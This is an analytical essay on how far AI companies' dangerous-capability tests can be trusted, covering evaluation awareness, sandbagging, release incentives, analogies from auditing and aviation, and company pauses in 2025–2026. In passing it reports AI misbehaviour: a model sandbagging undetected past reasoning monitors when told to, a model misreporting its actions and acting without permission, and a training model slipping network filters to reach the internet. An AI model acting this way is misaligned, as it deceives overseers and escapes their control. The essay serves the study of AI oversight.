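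For automated research, Anthropic now uses two criteria. It says that Opus 5.5 is far from being able to replace its researchers and engineers, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. The second criterion partly addresses METR's objection that research could speed up dangerously before AI fully automated it, but it is hard to measure. In the February survey, the median respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 had doubled their own productivity. A whole company's pace may increase much less, since experiments still take time and computing power, but with estimates this close to the threshold, the result could depend on how the pace is measured.

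Outsiders have partly supported Anthropic on this point. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November, METR (2026) judged that the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain. Mowshowitz, who reviews most of the major system cards, was much less satisfied. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he titled his discussion of the automated-research argument "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Earlier, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, he noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report and urged it to ask for one next time.

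It is easier to show that a model has crossed a danger threshold than to show that it hasn't, because one good demonstration may be enough. OpenAI defines its Critical level in cybersecurity partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had this ability. A company that wanted only reassuring results would not have published this conclusion, but OpenAI's findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability may still be less reliable.

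### Evaluation awareness

Tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises one. Anthropic now looks for this in the model's internal activity as well as in what it writes. In its automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of transcripts reached that level for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. It criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how the awareness had changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it takes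 the scenario to be fictional and plays along.

Anthropic has shown that it can investigate whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test. It suppressed the internal signals in Opus 4.6 associated with test recognition and reran its audits. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's report of modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and little effect on its other tests. The ordinary audits had therefore made the model look slightly better behaved than it was.

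Those audits measure how a model tends to behave. The worry with a dangerous-capability evaluation is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to seem less able. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag while evading the systems that monitor its written reasoning, and found that it could do so undetected. This shows that Astra can hide an ability, but not that it would do so without being told to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Still, finding no sign of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning is now weaker evidence that a low score is genuine. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation, that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might more often recognize that they are being tested, than the company believes.

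### How much a passed test is worth

Poor elicitation and sandbagging have the same effect on the numbers, because both lower the share of dangerous models that a test catches. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that the test wrongly raises the alarm on 5% of harmless models. If it catches 90% of dangerous models, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous is

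(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

If the test catches only 50% of dangerous models, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 12%.

Even the weak test is useful, since a pass lowers the chance from 20% to 12%. But people who mistake it for a strong test will think the remaining risk is 2.6%, when it is more than four times as high. They can be falsely reassured even when the company has reported every score honestly, because a pass looks the same on either test. A full account of the elicitation would help readers tell the tests apart, but none of the three companies in the STREAM comparison gave one.

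The answer also depends on the chance of danger before the test, which should rise as models approach a threshold.

| Chance of danger before the test | After passing a test that catches 90% | After passing a test that catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 12% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 34% |

If the previous model was only narrowly judged safe, the next one belongs nearer the bottom row. A pass would then be much less reassuring now than it was in 2024, even if the test still detected danger as well as it did then.

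Running more tests helps only if they miss dangerous models for different reasons. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing, passing two independent tests that each catch half of dangerous models lowers that chance to about 6.5%. But if both tests miss the same models, because one team used the same weak elicitation for both or because the model hid its ability each time, the chance falls only to about 12%. A long list of passed tests in a system card may therefore be little better evidence of safety than one passed test, and a single test by people with different methods could add more than several repeats by the same team.

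## Does a company's interest in release bias its tests?

Several tests by the same team can also be wrong in the same way because the people who run them would all prefer a result that allows release. An AI company earns nothing from a model it holds back, and its competitors will keep releasing theirs. Its testers share this interest in release to some degree. Many are paid partly in shares, most work towards a launch date that other departments have planned around, and all depend on the company for promotion.

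Suppose a tester owns shares worth $2 million, and a three-month delay would lower their value by 5%. A finding that delays the release would then cost the tester $100,000. Few people would falsify a safety test for that amount, but it could still bias their judgment. An evaluation involves dozens of decisions with more than one defensible answer, and a mild preference can tip many of them the same way. Owning shares also gives staff a reason to be careful, since a disaster could make the shares worthless. But a disaster is uncertain and may come years later, whereas a delay would lower the shares' value immediately.

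### Bias without lying

A company can only find the dangers it looks for, and it is more convenient to find those it already has a safeguard for. A company that has built biological classifiers can respond to an alarming biology test by switching them on and releasing the model. If a test shows that a model can sabotage research unnoticed, the company may have no safeguard to switch on. Staff choosing which tests to build first could drift towards the convenient threats while sincerely believing that those are the most urgent.

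Testers can always do more to elicit a model's capabilities. They can stop once they get an alarming score, but after a reassuring one they have to decide whether to try better tools, more attempts or further training. An approaching launch gives them an excuse to stop. Outsiders can't tell whether the resulting under-elicitation came from the deadline or from a lack of skill.

A company's interest in release can also affect where it sets a threshold, particularly if the people who set it know roughly how current models perform. If a model scores 40% and experts could reasonably put the threshold for danger anywhere between 35% and 60%, the choice of threshold determines whether the company needs new safeguards.

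When a borderline score looks alarming, staff look for bugs in the test, and they often find some. They have less reason to look for bugs when the score is reassuring. METR found a similar imbalance in Anthropic's survey on automated research, where the company followed up only the worrying answers. The effect can be large. In the earlier example, 20% of models are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of them but raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless models. Suppose staff re-examine every alarm and dismiss four-fifths of the false ones, but also a fifth of the real ones. The test then catches only 72% of dangerous models, though it seems to have improved because false alarms fall from 5% to 1%. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises from 2.6% to 6.6%.

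The choice of statistics can also affect the result. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment on whether GPT-4 could help people plan a biological attack. Experts and students worked through five stages, from thinking up a threat to releasing the agent. GPT-4 improved the experts' performance at all five stages and the students' at three. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate hypotheses and applied a standard correction for multiple tests, which made the threshold for statistical significance five times stricter. It then reported no significant effect. Chan argues that OpenAI should have added the improvements together because the stages are parts of one task, and that the total was significant for people who already had some expertise.

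An invented example shows how both results can come from the same data. Suppose that at each of five stages the model improves scores by one standard error, a gap that chance alone would produce about a third of the time. The correction requires a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, so no stage comes close. If the errors at the five stages are independent, though, the combined improvement is about 2.2 standard errors, which chance would produce only about 2.5% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, that is significant. (Scores from the same participants are rarely independent, so real data would be less clear-cut.)

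OpenAI's correction is a respectable method, and Chan gives no evidence that the company chose it to get a reassuring answer. The correction protects patients in a drug trial from drugs that only seem to work, but in a test for danger it makes testers more likely to miss a real effect, which is the more harmful mistake. A tester can therefore follow normal scientific caution and still favour release.

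### Reporting the better of two tests

A company also chooses what to publish. Suppose it runs two independent tests, each as good as the one above, and reports only the more reassuring result. A dangerous model now gets a reported pass unless both tests catch it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so 19% of dangerous models pass. Almost all harmless models pass, because both tests would have to raise a false alarm. The chance that a model with a reported pass is dangerous is

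(0.2 × 0.19) ÷ (0.2 × 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.9975) ≈ 4.5%.

A reader who sees that the model passed one good test will think the chance that it is dangerous is 2.6%. That underestimates the danger by nearly half, even though every published number is true. The gap grows with the number of tests the company can choose from.

| Independent tests run, with only the best result reported | Chance that a model with a reported pass is dangerous |
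|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 9.3% |
| 10 | 14% |

The "tests" could also be the same questions with different prompts, tools or scoring rules. Such variants tend to give similar results, which makes the effect smaller.

If the company had instead treated an alarm on either test as decisive, a model that passed both would have only a 0.3% chance of being dangerous. But nearly 10% of harmless models would also trigger an alarm, and each alarm could delay a release. A company that is harmed by false alarms but bears only part of the harm from missed dangers has a reason to prefer the weaker rule, and it can defend that choice as a way to avoid raising false alarms.

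### An interest in looking dangerous

Some incentives work in the opposite direction because, as Leicht observed, a frightening result can be good advertising. Companies do try to make their models look capable. Chan notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on a test of general knowledge. OpenAI had prompted the model to reason step by step, but listed the score beside rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

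The two incentives apply to different abilities. A model that finds flaws in software is valuable to paying customers, so a company has a commercial reason to bring out its full ability and announce it. Hardly anyone would buy a model because it can help make a pathogen. The bias towards reassuring results should therefore be strongest in biology and near any threshold that triggers costly safeguards. It should be weaker, or reversed, for cyber abilities that fall short of such a threshold.

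Outsiders could check for this bias by comparing how a company tests a model's skill for advertising with how it tests the model for danger. If the company gives the model more attempts and better tools in the advertised tests, its interest in release is a likely explanation, because it has shown it knows how to get the higher score. Outsiders can make this comparison only if companies fully describe how they elicited each result.

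### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence that money can distort safety reports comes from a two-year trial in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. The scheme's formal safeguards were that auditors needed a certificate, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports.

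The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different auditing system. For these plants, they chose auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned more. The engineers also re-measured pollution at some plants in the ordinary system to see how honestly its auditors reported.

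At those plants, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates (fine dust and soot) were over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from having better auditors. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. However, the researchers introduced all the changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed.

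An AI company's testers are its employees, so they are even closer to the company than a Gujarati auditor is to a plant, but the size of the effect in Gujarat probably doesn't apply to AI companies. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were evidently inventing readings. The plants wanted a report for the regulator, whereas an AI company also uses its results to protect itself and so has reason to want them accurate. The comparison is closest for results written for outsiders, such as those in a system card, and weakest for results that only the engineers see. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

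The cluster of readings just below the limit suggests bias, because honest measurement would rarely produce one. In principle, a reader could look for the same pattern in AI companies' results. Claude Opus 4's score in Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trial was slightly below the threshold and would be one data point. But so few companies publish numerical thresholds that nobody could yet distinguish a pattern from coincidence.

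### Industry-funded drug trials

Drug companies run or pay for many of the trials of their own products, so medicine is a closer parallel to internal evaluations. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would.

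Standard checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. A study can therefore pass the usual quality checks and still be biased towards its sponsor, for example because the sponsor compared its drug with a weak treatment. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told the University of Sydney (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

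Part of the gap may arise without bias, since companies have reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. A dangerous-capability evaluation looks for harm, so it is more like the part of a drug trial that looks for side effects than the part that tests whether the drug works. Cochrane had only four papers on side effects to combine. The best estimate was that sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results, but the plausible range ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is consistent with a large bias, no bias, or a bias in the other direction.

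Medical research therefore supports the claim that sponsors influence conclusions without obvious misconduct, but it gives no reliable figure for how often they overlook harm. Two of its findings apply best to AI companies. Conclusions don't always match results, a problem METR also criticised in Anthropic's argument about automated research, and ordinary quality checks fail to detect this. An AI company could therefore run tests that meet every technical standard and still draw conclusions that suit it.

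### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate part of its work to a manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, according to AirInsight, some employees have special permission to act for the FAA in confirming that designs meet its requirements. These employees have duties to the regulator as well as to their employer. One engineer told the Senate Commerce Committee that a line was crossed when he tested General Electric's engines for the FAA while also having to prepare them to pass the tests.

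Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, followed an 18-month investigation. It blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. The report also found several cases in which authorised representatives had failed to alert the FAA to possible safety problems. According to Business Jet Traveler, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but not with the FAA, and the concerns didn't lead to adequate design changes.

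Boeing's own tests had found part of the danger. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, activated without a command. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers, and had no legal duty to. The failure was in getting the test result to someone who could insist on a change.

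This is one case, and investigators studied it because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often delegation goes wrong. The committee's Republican leaders disagreed with the report, and the report itself acknowledges that aviation had become much safer over the previous two decades, while manufacturers continued to do much of the testing. For AI, the case is mainly a warning about what can happen after an accurate test. AI companies' testers are in one respect in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives, who had a regulator to report to and a formal duty to represent it. The aviation rules were also more specific than any AI capability threshold, yet Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft had complied with them. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe", the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told Fortune (2020).

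Aircraft makers fly their own prototypes and drug companies organise trials of their own drugs, even though the law is strict in both industries. They do this partly because nobody else knows the product as well or could afford the work. But a regulator can ask for the underlying data and refuse approval. If a company's interest in release biases tests even under those conditions, AI companies, which mostly don't face such a regulator, should expect at least some bias in theirs.

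### Direct evidence from AI companies

There is little evidence on whether a company's interest in release biases its tests of AI models. The most useful evidence would be a set of models that both a company and an outsider had tested under the same conditions, but no such set exists for dangerous capabilities. If interest had no effect, the company's score would be lower than the outsider's about half the time. Even five models could be informative, because the company's score would be lower on all five by chance only about 3% of the time.

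The closest thing to a comparison is RE-Bench, where METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same model. A bias towards reassuring results could explain the gap, but so could an honest team having less practice at the test, and the scores were not directly comparable. Neither METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research nor SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that the company had underestimated its model's abilities.

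Staff accounts are better evidence of pressure to release than of biased results. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests of their abilities. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. A Chinese summary of the report, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), says company spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

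The emails concern the security of the tests and do not show that anyone changed a score. They do show that people close to the testing could be overruled to meet a launch date. A deadline that leaves no time for monitoring probably also leaves little time for thorough elicitation, though this is an inference.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports that one of the three, Mikita Balesni, says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Colleagues who believe him may hesitate to take an awkward result outside the company for fear of losing their jobs.

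Koch and his co-authors also complain that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman admitted that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is an advocate in this dispute, and a security incident is not a test result. Still, this is the order of events we would expect if a company were slower to publish bad news that nobody else knew about.

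In November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relayed an Axios report that staff at Anthropic as well as OpenAI accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. These employees see their companies' priorities up close, but their opinion is little evidence about any particular test.

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra and Anthropic's extra safeguards for Opus 4 both went against the companies' interest in release, so that interest doesn't always prevail. These cases can't rule out a smaller bias, because readers see the unwelcome results a company published but not any it explained away. For now, the reasons to expect bias come mostly from other industries, and nobody can measure it in AI.

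### What a company can do about it itself

A company can put some of its testers outside the control of the people responsible for the launch, in a separate audit team that reports to the board. The board would also set the team members' pay and decide on their dismissal. Some evidence suggests that this separation helps even when everyone has the same employer. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams at a credit rating agency that judged the same complex securities. The surveillance team was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The study covers only one agency, and one team's greater accuracy does not guarantee that the other will act on its judgements.

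The audit team could follow the Gujarati scheme and repeat a random fifth of the company's tests without warning, using its own prompts and tools. Testers would then know that a lazy effort might be caught. The Gujarati scheme also paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. An AI company could similarly reward testers whose scores hold up when the audit team tries harder, and pay the audit team in salary instead of shares. These checks work less well for AI than for smoke. Two engineers measuring smoke with the same instrument should get similar readings, but two good teams can get very different performances from the same model. A large gap between the testers' and the audit team's results would therefore be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove bias.

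The board may be the weak point, because directors who own shares or answer to investors share the interest in release. Asking employees about pressure is not enough if nobody has to act on the answers. Boeing surveyed staff about undue pressure in 2016, two years before the first crash. An internal audit team would be most useful against carelessness and deadline pressure in the departments below the board, but it could do little about a board that wanted a reassuring answer.

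Another remedy is for a company to set the threshold, the list of tests and the method of analysis before anyone sees a result. The company could not then report only the more favorable of two tests, because readers would know that it had planned both. OpenAI would also have prevented the dispute over its GPT-4 experiment if it had stated in advance whether it would judge the five stages together or separately. To make the plan credible, a company could give a dated copy to someone outside.

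Committing to a test plan in advance can't correct a bias already in the plan, because the company can choose a convenient threat to test for, a lenient threshold or weak methods for drawing out the model's capabilities. A rigid plan can also become unsuitable when a model behaves unexpectedly or becomes too capable for a test to measure. A reasonable rule would let staff add precautions freely but require the company to publish a dated explanation for any change that makes release easier.

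Companies could also disclose more about who did the testing and what those testers stood to gain. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average score for describing how evaluators were chosen and paid was 0.15, the lowest of nine categories. Three reports gave minimal information on this and the other 17 gave none. Brundage and colleagues want to require outside auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit.

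When the testers are employees, disclosing their tie to the company adds little, since everyone knows who pays them. It would be more useful to disclose whether they hold shares, whether their bonuses depend on the launch date, how many days they had for the test, and whether a manager could overrule them. A reader who learned that the team had four days and a bonus tied to the launch would rightly trust a pass less. But Bero's remark about drug studies implies that a reader can know a bias is likely without knowing how large it is. Only a repeat of the test by someone without the same interest could begin to measure it.

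## Do the results change what companies do?

A test that misses some dangers can still make AI safer if the company acts on the ones it finds. Alfour knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted, but companies have acted on their own tests. Since 2025, they have added safeguards, limited access, slowed one launch and cancelled another after worrying internal results. Most of these decisions seem to have delayed them by weeks rather than months, however, and companies have also shortened tests, published results late and loosened their own rules about what they must do after a bad result.

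### Decisions that followed a test

The table covers six decisions that companies made after testing their own models.

| Date | Model | Result | Threshold | Decision | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 63% in a trial of planning a biological weapon, against 25% with only the internet | Known biological weapons; Anthropic could not rule it out | Stronger safeguards from launch | Computing for classifiers |
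| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice | High in biology; OpenAI treated it as crossed | Stronger safeguards from launch | Computing and staff time for safeguards |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Strong cyber abilities | None known | Access for approved organisations only | Sales to everyone else |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Could find and exploit unknown security flaws without guidance | Critical in cybersecurity | Slower development; strongest cyber functions for a few testers only | A delay of unknown length; some lost uses |
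| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | More deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its task | OpenAI's bar for release, which is not a capability threshold | Cancelled | A release planned for October |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below the threshold, in Anthropic's judgement | New biological weapons | Released | None |

The two decisions from 2025 constrained the models without any known delay. In both cases the company added safeguards before it had confirmed that the model was dangerous. Anthropic had reported in January 2025 that a prototype of its classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7%. But a company can use these safeguards and still launch on time, so these cases don't show what it would do if a result threatened the launch itself.

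Claude Mythos Preview is harder to classify. Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations, according to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes Mythos as Anthropic's most cyber-capable model and reports that the company released a safer version in June. Anthropic's head of product management for research said then that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to the same article. Anthropic evidently gave up sales because of what the model could do. But if no threshold required it to, outsiders could not have predicted the decision, and they can't tell whether Anthropic would make the same one again. OpenAI similarly held back its early model GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019, then released the full version nine months later.

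With Astra, OpenAI did roughly what its safety framework promised. On August 7, 2026, it announced that, after internal evaluations, it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities. The framework then required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, Axios reported. OpenAI also expanded its testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. Further evaluations confirmed the Critical rating, which OpenAI announced on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. During these tests, the model found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them.

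OpenAI then limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). The company warned that the new safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work had nothing to do with security. It also conceded that the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own security weaknesses. These measures burden customers as well as OpenAI.

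The delay is harder to measure because OpenAI had not published a launch date. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Astra was on sale by September 4, four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown. The delay was about three weeks if OpenAI had planned to launch in mid-August, but there was no delay if it had always planned to launch in early September.

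OpenAI went further with the next model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but cancelled the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it wrote better than its predecessors and was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product that customers would probably have wanted. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

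These were alignment tests, so the cancellation shows that an internal test can stop a release, but not that a dangerous-capability evaluation has done so. The difference matters for policy because a company can often respond to a dangerous capability by adding a classifier or restricting who can use the model, but it is harder to guard against a model that misreports its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that there was also a trade-off, since a model that stays strictly within its task may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle.

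The setback was moderate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale in the meantime.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold for new biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, though he doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. We can learn little from a pass about whether a company heeds its evaluations, because it would presumably have released the model without the test too. Only a result that conflicts with the company's commercial interest can show whether it does, and Astra is the best example so far.

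### What triggered OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also halted some of its training and research in the summer and autumn of 2026. Most of these pauses followed something going wrong, so they don't prove that evaluations work.

| Date | Trigger | Was it a planned test result? | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed July 20 | Failures while staff were using a long-running model | No; existing tests had missed them | Paused staff access to the model |
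| July | The Hugging Face breach | No, although it happened during testing | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools |
| August 7 | Evaluations could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Yes | Slowed Astra and monitored all its use of tools |
| Disclosed August 18 | The breach, the evidence about Astra and fast research progress | Partly | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; kept its largest planned run on hold |
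| September 20 to 25 | A model in training reached the internet | No | Stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |

The first case counts against the tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work on hard problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the evaluations before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on what it had learned. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praised the pause and the disclosure but thought the company was treating symptoms. He thinks a model that gets round its instructions to finish a task is fundamentally misaligned, and that people have "become numb to all this".

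OpenAI's first response to problems in its cyber tests was also modest. After agents caused an outage on an internal system in early July, the security team blocked a known weakness and removed exposed credentials. OpenAI then resumed the evaluations. The broader halt came after the breach at Hugging Face.

OpenAI attributed the August pause to both the breach and, "separately", the evidence about Astra, and outsiders can't tell exactly how much each contributed. The company told Fried that after the breach it had paused some frontier training, including training related to Astra, while it strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment controls. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also presented the new security measures as a response to the hack, so the breach probably accounts for most of the pause. Astra had no part in the breach, so the extra restrictions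 on that model resulted from the evaluations.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figures. During the pause, many of Astra's training and evaluation runs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work got priority.

The September pause began with an incident during training on September 20. A model working on a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) explains. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Instead of restarting the run, OpenAI decided to begin a new one with more alignment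 training. Training and internal use resumed on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, so the wider pause lasted about a week.

A failed safety assumption prompted this pause, not a capability score. OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The second assumption held but the first did not, so OpenAI stopped work until it could repair and retest its controls. A company that writes down what must be true for training to be safe can act on any evidence that it isn't true, whether from a test or an accident. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how OpenAI then moved training offline and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers.

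According to 北京商报, a Beijing business newspaper, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training after its models reached outside systems during tests by partner organisations.

So far, incidents have led to broader action than test results have. This doesn't necessarily mean that people have stopped reacting to evaluations, as Leicht feared. A capability result concerns one model, whereas a containment failure may affect every model the company is training. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) also reports that OpenAI expects more pauses as AI develops and new problems emerge. These measures fall short of the halt that Alfour wants. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted and slower releases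 but noted that "neither is stopping".

### Less time to test, and late reports

A company can also avoid acting on results by giving testers too little time to get them. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, down from months. Some people testing o3 had less than a week. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said they found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

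OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But a team with seven days would have to work about 26 times as fast to do what once took six months. Automation may make that possible for multiple-choice questions, but is much less likely to do so for an experiment in which people spend days planning a weapon, or for the slow trial and error that brings out a new model's abilities.

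Criddle also reported that OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to see how far someone could adapt them for misuse, but had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and weaker model. The company replied that there was no agreed recipe for such tests and that it was confident in its methods. If a company tests a weaker model than the one it sells, a reassuring result has little bearing on the decision to release.

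Outside evaluators still faced short deadlines in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues complain of "razor-thin" turnaround times that prevent a confident assessment. They also argue that the industry has long seen safety work as something that slows a launch, when it should be a requirement. OpenAI's decision to do more testing on Astra shows that a company will sometimes make time after a warning sign, but a short first round of tests is less likely to reveal one.

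Several companies released models before they published any safety results, or without publishing them at all:

- OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, at the start of February 2025 and published the system card more than three weeks later.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental.
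- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card only in August. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

A company that publishes its report late may still have had every test result before the launch. But readers can't tell whether anyone used the results in the decision to launch, and criticism comes after the public already has the model. Google's and OpenAI's reasons also depend on the company's own judgment of whether a model is experimental or at the frontier. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has narrowed this discretion by requiring large developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model.

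### Rules that changed

A threshold constrains a company only if the company can't easily change it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened parts of their safety frameworks, and some of their reasons are better than others.

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its testing policy to allow six months instead of three between comprehensive tests of a model it was still improving. The company said the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality elicitation. The change is reasonable, because a careful test twice a year may find more than a rushed one every quarter, but a new ability can also go unnoticed for longer.

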